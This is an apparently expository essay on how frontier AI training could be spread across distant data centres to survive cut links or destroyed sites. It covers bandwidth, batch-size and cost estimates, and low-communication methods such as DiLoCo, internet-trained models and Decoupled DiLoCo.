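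The table shows roughly what the link would have to carry for a model with one trillion parameters. The intervals and the amount of text are assumptions.

| Work | Data sent between sites | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at both sites | 16 terabits each way every 20 seconds | 800 gigabits per second |
| Reinforcement learning, with attempts generated at the second site | New parameters every 10 minutes | 27 gigabits per second |
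| Synthetic data from the second site | One trillion tokens of text a day | 0.4 gigabits per second |

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says that pretraining typically stays at one site while other work moves between sites. It does not attribute this claim to Microsoft, whose own article describes "nearly real-time model training" across sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that the later stages of training are much less sensitive to delays.

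Dividing the work this way would give less protection than having both sites train the model. The site generating attempts has recent parameters but does not need the optimizer state. If a strike destroyed the training site, the other site would have suitable chips and a usable model, but it could not resume training properly without a full checkpoint.

### When the link fails

If a construction crew cuts the cable between two sites during a synchronous run, neither site can compute the overall average of the gradients, so the GPUs at both sit idle.

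In the best case, the network reroutes the traffic within seconds. A detour of 1,000 kilometers adds about 5 milliseconds. Even if the detour has a tenth of the original capacity, the exchange in the example would take 4 seconds instead of 0.4. Tootoonchian prefers solutions like this, where the network handles its own faults and the training software can ignore them.

If no other route exists, the software usually times out and stops the job. Engineers can then wait for the repair or restart the job from a checkpoint at one site. Elastic software could drop one site automatically, much as Google's software dropped a slice.

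Dropping a site is harder when there are only two, because a broken link and the destruction of the other site both look like a lost connection. If both sites continued alone, they would train on different data and produce two different models. Engineers could not expect averaging those models after thousands of steps to give the same result as an uninterrupted run. They could keep one model and discard the other site's work, or use a training method that tolerates long separations, such as DiLoCo.

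The operator can prevent this by deciding in advance which site continues, but then the run stops if a strike destroys that site. A small computer at a third location could solve the problem by allowing whichever site it can still reach to continue, or only one of them if it can reach both. It would need connections to both sites that do not depend on the broken link.

Continuing at one site also saves time. If a run used all the chips at both Fairwater sites, Atlanta would contribute about 63 percent of the computing. A 12-hour break in the link would delay the run by 12 hours if both sites waited, but by only about 4.4 hours, plus the time needed to reorganize, if Atlanta continued alone. Wisconsin could do other work in the meantime.

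A sudden stop can also affect the electricity supply, because hundreds of thousands of GPUs reduce their power use at once. Microsoft can smooth such changes by running extra work on idle GPUs, having GPUs enforce their own power limits, and storing energy on site.

### When a site fails

Destroying a site causes the same immediate problem as breaking the link, but the site's chips are permanently lost. Microsoft built both Fairwater sites to the same design, with similar Nvidia GPUs, which would give the surviving site an advantage over the replacement clusters considered earlier. If the surviving site held a complete copy of the model and optimizer state, it might resume training within minutes or hours.

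The setback would then depend mostly on how much computing was left. Suppose a 90-day run used both sites fully and lost one on day 30, with no replacement. The remaining 60 days of work would take about 95 days if 63 percent of the computing remained, or about 163 days if 37 percent remained, so the run would finish roughly five or fifteen weeks late.

The planned expansion would make the two sites much less equal. If Wisconsin grows as Epoch AI projects and Atlanta does not, Wisconsin will have about 85 percent of the combined computing in 2028. A run that used both sites fully would then depend on Wisconsin almost as much as a single-campus run depends on its campus. More sites of similar size would restore some of the protection, and Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* mentions several identical sites under construction elsewhere in the United States.

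### What distant sites still share

Two long-distance cable routes that look separate on a network map may share a bridge or trench for part of the way, so one accident can cut both. Microsoft calls its network highly resilient but also tries to make the connections as direct as possible. For a training run that exchanges only gradients, a longer backup route that avoids the main one is worth the few milliseconds it adds.

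Distant sites can also belong to the same interconnected power grid. A local fault would rarely affect both, but a very large blackout could. Backup generators would help, but Microsoft left them out for the GPUs at Atlanta. It also left out duplicate power connections and batteries to cover short interruptions. It judged the local grid reliable enough to provide power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year.

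This saving makes sense in ordinary operation. Llama 3's training run lost up to 130 hours in 54 days, so another hour or so a year would hardly have mattered. But the 99.99 percent figure describes normal conditions. A war could cause much longer outages, which would stop GPUs without backup power even in an undamaged building.

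## A design for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

A run spread over two sites can lose more than half its chips when one is destroyed. With many smaller sites, each loss would matter less. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design that spreads an ordinary synchronous run over 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Epoch AI was studying whether a shortage of electricity would hold back AI training, and did not consider attacks.

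Many gas plants run only when demand peaks, so they have capacity to spare for most of the year. The 23 plants could each supply between 300 and 800 megawatts more, for a total of 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply that much to data centers, but expects that companies could find similar amounts of power nearby.

### The model and the critical batch size

Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of Nvidia GB200s, or 3.7 million GPUs. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model uses only 4 trillion of its parameters for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needs

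6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ operations

That is about 100 times as many as for Grok 4, the largest run when the study appeared. If the GPUs achieve 30 percent of their peak speed, the 10-gigawatt run takes 100 days.

The sites have to exchange gradients after every batch, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise, but once it is precise enough, adding more text improves the step very little.

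The critical batch size marks this turning point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express it with two formulas. To reach a given quality with batches of size B, a run needs

tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)
steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where D_min and S_min are the fewest tokens and the fewest steps that could ever be enough. At the critical size, the run needs twice the minimum of each. Batches four times larger would cut the steps by 38 percent but require two and a half times as many tokens.

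Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. From this, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for its run. At that size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps and must compute each one in about 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

### Exchanging gradients around a ring

Epoch AI set a limit of 250 milliseconds for each exchange, about 5 percent of the computing time. Even if all the GPUs sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would finish no more than about 5 days late.

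In the design, each site connects only to its two neighbors in a ring. The all-reduce sends partial sums in both directions around the ring, so the signals travel the length of one full circuit, which is 4,800 kilometers. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, this adds 24 milliseconds of delay. The switching equipment at all 23 sites adds less than 1 millisecond in total.

Sending the data takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), and nearly all of it has to cross every link in each direction. With 6 petabits per second between neighbors, the exchange takes

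1.15 / 6 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

The sites could also be much farther apart. In an earlier study of the limits to AI growth, Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop connecting major American data centers. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around it, which would bring this exchange to just under the limit.

### What the network would cost

| Item | Quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
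| Digging and laying the cable | 4,800 km at $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km at $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches | About 240 at each of 23 sites, at $21,600 each | $119 million |

The total is about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates it would cost to build the data centers. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

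This total is probably too low because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, a 6-petabit link needs 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. Assuming each costs $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of less than $5 million for all the amplifiers also looks low, because long routes need one every 60 to 100 kilometers, according to Patel and colleagues, and each of the 120 fiber pairs would need its own.

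Microsoft's spending also suggests a higher price. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel said the company had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals may cover far more than one training network, but even $10 billion would be about 4 percent of the combined cost of this design's data centers and racks.

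Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. The cable would cross many states, and Epoch AI acknowledges that permitting would be complex. It does not estimate how long the permits would take, or how much engineering work the software would need.

### The assumptions that matter most

The design needs dedicated fiber. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, each exchange would take 32 hours, and all 1.8 million would take more than 6,000 years. Six petabits per second is 15 times the maximum Microsoft has given for the network connecting its Fairwater sites. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect 1 petabit per second between distant regions in the near future. At that speed, each exchange would take about 1.2 seconds, and together the exchanges would delay the run by 25 days if the GPUs waited for them.

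The sites would not have to wait for most of the exchange if they overlapped it with computing, as in Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers. The backward pass takes roughly two-thirds of a step, here about 3.2 seconds, so even a 1.2-second exchange could mostly fit into that time. Epoch AI's assumption that computing and communication do not overlap is deliberately pessimistic.

The batch size is much less certain. One of the larger models that Bergsma and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion parameters and saw about 100 billion tokens, so Epoch AI is extrapolating to 20,000 times as much data. If the useful batch turned out to be smaller, the run would need more exchanges, with less computing between them:

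| Batch size | Computing time per batch | Delay to a 100-day run without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 seconds | 4.5 days |
| 500 million tokens | 2.2 seconds | 10 days |
| 250 million tokens | 1.1 seconds | 20 days |
| 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 seconds | 79 days |

Later evidence is mixed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites measurements in which the critical batch size grew rapidly early in a training run and then leveled off. If it also levels off in very large runs, a batch of 1.1 billion tokens may be too large. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, tolerates large batches better than AdamW, the version of Adam that Bergsma and colleagues used. In a test on 3 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower error than AdamW with batches two and three times as large.

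As a rough check, scaling up DeepSeek's batch size of 63 million tokens by the same square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens of data. The delay would then be about 7 days, which is still modest.

A company could also buy more bandwidth, since most of the cost in Epoch AI's budget is for digging. Quadrupling the fiber and switches would raise the $410 million to about $860 million and cut the exchange to 72 milliseconds. The transceivers would quadruple in cost as well. More fiber would not reduce the 24 milliseconds the signals spend traveling.

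### When a link or a site fails

Each site holds between 3 and 8 percent of the capacity. In two cases, a pair of power plants is only about a kilometer apart, so the data centers beside them might count as a single site. The larger of these combined sites would hold about 9 percent of the capacity, so losing any one site would still leave more than 90 percent of the chips.

The surviving sites would also have the model. Its parameters and optimizer state take up about 1 petabyte, or roughly 9 gigabytes per GPU at the smallest site, so every site has room for a complete copy.

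However, the run would still stop, because today's standard communication software restarts the whole job after any network error, as *R2CC* (2025) explains. Spreading the run over many sites then makes it less reliable, because it depends on all 23 sites and 23 links. Suppose each of them fails once during the run, for six hours, and no two fail together. If all the sites wait each time, the run loses 11.5 days. If the working sites carry on, the run loses almost no time to link failures and the equivalent of six hours of the full run to site failures, plus the time needed to reorganize.

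To keep training, the sites must exchange gradients without the missing link. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this for networks inside data centers. The network can send the same messages by another route, or the training software can change which data each chip sends and where. In grid-like networks, changing the messages generally works better, because rerouted traffic competes with other traffic for the same links.

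The difference would be large in a ring. When a link fails, the only other route between its two sites is the long way around, so rerouting would roughly double the traffic on all the remaining links. But a ring with one break is still a line. The sites at both ends can send their gradients toward the middle, with each site along the way adding its own, and the middle site can send the totals back out. Each link then carries the gradient once in each direction, as before, so the exchange still takes about 0.22 seconds. The same method works when a site is lost, because its former neighbors become the two ends of the line.

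The software from Meta's twelve-copy test already re-forms a ring without a failed member, although only across neighboring buildings. Salpekar and colleagues designed it for 10 to 20 copies of the model, close to the 23 sites here. It drops any copy that does not respond for 60 seconds. A failure during an exchange can leave only some copies with the finished totals. Those copies continue, and the others fetch the current model from them.

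The surviving sites must also divide the missing site's share of the batch. The software has to support unequal shares anyway, because the largest site has two and a half times the capacity of the smallest. Without the largest site, a full-size batch would take about 5.2 seconds instead of 4.8.

Partial damage to a link is easier to tolerate. If an accident cut half the fiber pairs between two sites, every exchange would lengthen to about 0.41 seconds. Without overlap, the run would be about 4 percent slower until the cable was repaired.

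### What spare routes would add

A second break is much more serious because it splits the line into two groups that cannot exchange gradients. If two sites on opposite sides of the ring were lost, the other 21 would still have at least 84 percent of the chips, but the larger group might have only about half. Two cable cuts could split the run in the same way without damaging any chips. Nobody can guard 4,800 kilometers of buried cable, but repairing a cable is usually much faster than rebuilding a data center.

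A second cable between the same neighbors, in a separate trench, would protect against cuts but not against the loss of a site, because both cables end at the same places. The Korean telecommunications company KT already sells AI data center connections with alternative paths, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects*.

Links that skip a site would help in both cases. If every site also had a direct link, along a separate route, to the site two places away in each direction, splitting the network would require the loss of at least four sites or at least four links. The extra cables would total about 9,600 kilometers and cost roughly $700 million at Epoch AI's prices, excluding transceivers. This would be one of the few expenses in the design that are purely for resilience.

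The sites would still share some risks. All 23 plants burn gas, so losing a major pipeline could stop several at once. During a heat wave, the grid could also need many of the plants at the same time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. A run that can shift work away from a site during those hours already has much of the software it needs to continue after losing a site.

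### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI concludes that the design is feasible but expects companies to choose a single large campus whenever they can get enough power for one. A campus needs approval from fewer authorities, and the builder has to find skilled workers and materials in only one place. Training there is simpler and has fewer points of failure. A campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for distant sites, while a method that needs more communication might work only on a campus.

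In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicted that single-site training would probably remain the norm for the next two years. The planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have about twice the computing capacity that the largest run was likely to need by then. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The developer Crusoe says one of its campuses could eventually reach 10 gigawatts, as much as all 23 sites in the design combined.

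The main argument for dispersal is still electricity. Utilities hesitate to build expensive infrastructure for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to spread runs above 10 gigawatts over several sites, each drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. A company following this pattern might build five 2-gigawatt sites. Losing one would remove 20 percent of the capacity, more than twice as much as losing any site in the 23-site design.

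## DiLoCo: training with rare synchronization, in experiments and over the internet

The 23-site design needs 6 petabits per second between neighbors because its sites exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, removes most of that traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. An operator could connect distant sites with ordinary leased lines, and damage to the network would matter much less. But the sites no longer perform the same calculation as one large cluster, so the finished model may be worse.

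### How DiLoCo works

A learner is a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model, for example all the chips at one site. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe each round of training as follows:

1. All M learners start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, usually with the AdamW optimizer. Learner m ends up with the parameters θ_m.
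3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the learners average the differences.
4. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, and every learner starts the next round from the result.

In symbols, the third stage is

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m
Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

Researchers call Δ_m an outer gradient because the outer optimizer treats it like one, although it is really the sum of H separate updates. Subtracting Δ from θ_old would simply set the shared model to the average of the learners' models. The developers of DiLoCo got much better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and an outer learning rate η, the fourth stage is

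v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ
θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. If v_old was 0.10 and η is 0.4, v_new is 0.17 and the parameter moves to about 0.907. It moves a little further than under plain averaging because earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

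Each learner keeps its own AdamW state between rounds and does not send it, so the sites exchange only one number per parameter each round.

### Total and peak bandwidth

If two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism, at 16 bits per number, each sends the other 2 terabytes after every step. Over 100,000 steps, that adds up to 200 petabytes each way. Exchanging outer gradients every 100 steps instead reduces the total to 2 petabytes each way.

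However, the size of each exchange does not change. Every 2,000 seconds, the sites have to send 16 terabits at once, and in the basic version of DiLoCo the chips sit idle until the exchange is finished. At 800 gigabits per second, this takes 20 seconds, so the chips are idle for 1 percent of the time. At 80 gigabits per second, it takes 200 seconds, and they are idle for 9 percent of the time.

The bandwidth an operator has to buy therefore falls much less than the total traffic. Charles and colleagues simulated a model with 405 billion parameters whose chips compute 95 percent of the time. Data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second between data centers. DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps cut total traffic by a factor of 100 but still needed 34 gigabits per second, about a tenth of the bandwidth.

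Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the peak as well by making three changes.

First, the researchers divided the model into fragments of three layers each and sent them at different times. With two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, the learners might synchronize the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350.

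Second, the learners keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the combined version arrives, each learner has trained its own version further, so the software takes a weighted average of the two. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, the drop in quality was negligible when the exchange took up to 10 training steps, but the researchers recommend no more than five.

Third, they compressed each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, enough for a sign and one of eight sizes. The receiving learner added up the numbers at full precision. Sending 4-bit numbers worked as well as sending 32-bit ones, while leaving some numbers out gave worse results.

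The table applies these changes to the trillion-parameter example, assuming the model has 108 layers and so 36 fragments. The last column shows the bandwidth needed to finish each exchange within one 20-second step.

| Method | Data each site sends over the run | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 200 petabytes | 800 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps | 2 petabytes | 800 gigabits per second |
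| The same, in 36 fragments | 2 petabytes | 22 gigabits per second |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 petabytes | 5.6 gigabits per second |

Douillard and colleagues tested the full method by training a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two learners. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, matched that of data parallelism. The learners sent 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction like the one in the table. The model scored slightly higher than the data-parallel model on two question-answering tests and about two points lower on a third. The researchers estimate that the run would take less than 9 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second, compared with 1,097 for data parallelism.

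Larger models do not necessarily need faster links, because each training step also takes longer. In the researchers' simulation, models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second.

### How much quality it costs

In the original 2023 experiments, model quality fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the models were small, and researchers did not know whether larger ones would lose more quality or less.

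Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight learners. The learners synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination, the researchers tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then used the pattern in these results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune in the same way. They trained every model except the smallest on 20 tokens per parameter.

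The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with data parallelism:

| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Results got worse with more learners, but the penalty was smaller for larger models. Two learners did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above. But with four learners, the penalty was about the same at 10 billion parameters as at 2.4 billion, so it may not keep shrinking. Better-tuned settings might have reduced the penalty further.

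DiLoCo with a single learner saves no communication, but it still beat data parallelism at every model size because of its outer momentum. An operator with one campus could therefore get some of DiLoCo's advantage without spreading training across sites.

A 0.3 percent difference in loss is easier to interpret as the extra computing needed to close it. In the study, the loss under data parallelism was roughly proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. For four learners at 10 billion parameters, the exact gap was 0.29 percent, and closing it would take a model about 3 percent larger. A larger model also needs more tokens, so the computing would rise by about 6 percent. For eight learners at 2.4 billion parameters, the same calculation gives an increase of about 25 percent. These increases would add roughly 6 and 23 days to a 90-day run.

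Epoch AI estimates a larger penalty, equivalent to dividing the computing by 1.5 when a run goes from one learner to eight. The comparison is with one-learner DiLoCo, which performs better than data parallelism. If every eightfold increase carries the same penalty, a run with 10,000 learners would need about 6 times as much computing as a centralized one. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, but it suggests DiLoCo suits a few large sites much better than thousands of small ones.

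The interval between exchanges matters less. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results. At longer intervals, the loss rose as exchanges became rarer, but less so for larger models. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than data parallelism did, so an operator can use more chips at once. Its results held up when they trained on up to 16 times as many tokens, which is closer to how companies train models today.

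### Less favorable findings

Some 2026 papers are more critical, especially of what happens during an exchange. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, point out that DiLoCo still relies on the all-reduce, so one slow or failed link can hold up every learner, although the exchanges are rarer than in data parallelism. The learners cannot just skip a failed exchange, because without regular synchronization their models may drift too far apart. (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a version that doesn't wait for missing learners.)

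Koneputugodage and colleagues propose keeping the learners' models only approximately in sync. For example, pairs of learners can average their models while a slower average over all the learners runs in the background. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, this left the chips idle much less than DiLoCo did, and training progress was comparable or nearly identical.

Training during an exchange can also cause problems, because the combined update is out of date by the time it arrives. In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to handle this. Applying each update a full round late made the models learn more slowly. Correcting the late update with each learner's newest results helped, but the learners then applied different updates, so their models could diverge.

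Their own method alternates between two versions of the model, so the learners can train one while the other is in transit. It had the lowest loss of the overlapping methods they compared, but they tested it only on models of up to 500 million parameters, with up to 16 learners.

Some competitors to DiLoCo synchronize at every step but send less data. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) exchanges only the fast-moving parts of the gradients and lets each machine accumulate the rest. The paper reports a loss similar to that of ordinary training with full exchange.

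None of this research shows how well DiLoCo would perform in a frontier run. Charles and colleagues trained their 10-billion-parameter models with about 1.2 × 10²² operations each, and Grok 4 took about 40,000 times as many. The small penalty at that scale is encouraging, but a company would want a much larger test before spending billions of dollars on a run.

### Models trained over the public internet

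The largest practical tests come from groups that pool machines over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026 and compares it with two earlier ones. The table also includes Pluralis-8B, which the *Agora* team trained. The number of operations is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
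|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at once, at least 70 in total | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines in total | 3 × 10²² |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with outer gradients compressed to 8 bits. Its participants trained for about 38 minutes, then waited 8.3 minutes for the gradient exchange, so they spent 82 percent of their time computing. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and waited 70 seconds, which raised the share of time spent computing to 94.5 percent even though the model was seven times larger.

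Covenant's improvement came from much stronger compression. Out of every 4,096 numbers in the outer gradient, each participant sent only the 64 largest. It saved the rest and added most of their value to the next round's outer gradient, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Each number it sent took 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, or on average

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

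That is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits, and it reduces a complete update to about 2 gigabytes.

Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds seem too low for a whole participant, because downloading the updates of up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes, would take 10 minutes. They would be consistent with a 70-second exchange if they applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. In that case, Covenant needed about 4 gigabits per second per participant, which is more than most homes have but cheap for a data center. Each participant's download also grows with the number of participants, so this way of exchanging updates would become slow with hundreds of them.

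Covenant-72B is a reasonably good model for its size. It answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 percent against 84.3). But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and used different data, so the comparison does not measure how much rare synchronization reduced the model's quality. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

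Pluralis-8B departed from the upward trend in size because its developers were trying to solve a different problem. Most participants had consumer GPUs that could not hold the whole model, so each machine held one of seven groups of layers. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same total computing power, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s would have.

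Larger runs may follow. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant planned to train a trillion-parameter model. 0G, which develops its own distributed training system, says it has scaled the system to 107 billion parameters, but describes the result as a training framework, not a finished model like Covenant.

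All of these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as many operations as training Grok 4, a model from 2025. Covenant-72B had 17 or so simultaneous participants with at least eight GPUs each, perhaps 140 in total, while the largest frontier runs use 100,000 or more. Still, these small runs show that low-communication training works outside a laboratory, over ordinary connections and with participants who come and go.

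### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In pretraining, the chips have to keep combining their updates to the model, and DiLoCo only makes this less frequent. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, the machines that generate the attempts don't need to communicate with one another. They receive new parameters from time to time and send back text.

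The attempts can also come from a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates behind the newest one. This helps over slow connections because machines can keep working with the old parameters until the new ones arrive. Sending a model with 32 billion parameters, which is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, takes about 8.5 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest reinforcement learning run of its kind. The company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and more than 800 machines on the internet generated attempts at tasks to train it on. Software scored each attempt against others at the same task. When all the attempts at a task did equally well, they were no use for training, so the software discarded them and the machines generated more. As a result, generating attempts took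 four times as much computing as training on them.

At that ratio, 80 percent of the computing can be almost anywhere. Suppose an operator divides this work equally among eight sites and keeps the training at a ninth. Losing one of the eight would remove 10 percent of the total capacity, and the others could continue as before. Losing the training site would stop the run, but the operator would need to replace only 20 percent of the capacity. It could convert two of the eight generating sites to training if they had suitable chips and a recent checkpoint with the optimizer state.

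This kind of work is also becoming more important. In its study of the 23-site design, Epoch AI noted that much of the computing in a run that large would in practice go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data rather than pretraining. A project at that stage would be easier to disperse than the pretraining figures suggest.

### How far internet training can grow

Epoch AI thinks it is probably technically possible to train a frontier-scale model over the internet. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model 8 times the size of INTELLECT-1. Training it would take about 64 times as much computing, because larger models also need more data. Sending updates while training continues could double the size again and quadruple the computing.

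Together, these improvements would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4's training used more than 30 times as many, so a frontier run would also need faster connections or less frequent exchanges. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tested all these techniques together or at such a scale.

It expects the number of available chips to be the harder limit. Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether they can, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks that pooled many people's machines:

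- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the original GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

These comparisons suggest that the largest internet networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Organizers would have to persuade or pay people to contribute computing power, while the companies that already own enough chips have little reason to train this way.

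### What changes for a state or a large company

A government or large company that disperses its own chips doesn't have to recruit anyone, so Epoch AI's main reason for doubt doesn't apply to it. It can also buy much faster connections than volunteers have. In the 23-site design, each link carries about 1.15 petabits in each direction every 4.8 seconds, an average of 240 terabits per second. If the sites synchronized every 100 steps and spread the traffic evenly over time, each link would need about 2.4 terabits per second in each direction, even without compression. Three 800-gigabit transceivers at each end of a link could carry that, compared with 7,500 in the original design.

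Rare synchronization protects against strikes mainly by making the network much easier to duplicate and repair. An operator could lease capacity on several independent cable routes, any one of which might be enough to keep the run going. The sites could also wait out some outages. In the 2023 experiments, exchanging updates only once every 500 steps did little harm, although the models were small. If each step takes 20 seconds, that leaves almost three hours between exchanges.

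Low-communication training also makes it practical to use smaller sites in more places, including older data centers without fast links to the others. An attacker would then have more sites to find. Epoch AI notes that governments can easily track computing in a few huge data centers or in several large ones joined by dedicated fiber, but that tracking would be harder if frontier training could run over the ordinary internet.

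Low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips or the amount of electricity that a run needs. A state with 100,000 accelerators can spread them over 10 sites and connect them cheaply, but the quality penalty means they achieve somewhat less than they would on one campus.

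## Decoupled DiLoCo: continuing a run when a site drops out

Ordinary DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but every learner has to take part in each one. If a strike destroyed one site, the others would finish their round of training and then wait for an update that never arrived. Decoupled DiLoCo, a version Google researchers published in April 2026, lets the remaining sites keep training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a trade-off familiar from distributed databases. Synchronous training keeps every copy of the model identical, so one failure stops them all. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies differ somewhat so that training can continue through failed chips and broken connections.

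### Learners and the syncer

Each learner trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data and never waits for another learner. It communicates with a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared version of the model and the state of the outer optimizer. Learners communicate directly with one another only when one is recovering from a long failure.

The syncer does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) without accelerators. Google divides it into shards, one for each learner. If a learner fails, its shard keeps running and gives the missing learner a weight of zero, so the shards can combine their results as usual.

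As in the streaming version of DiLoCo, the software divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. Google used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, which means that the learners send one fragment at every step. An exchange works like this:

1. After each step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
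2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported.
3. It collects the fragment from those learners and combines their changes.
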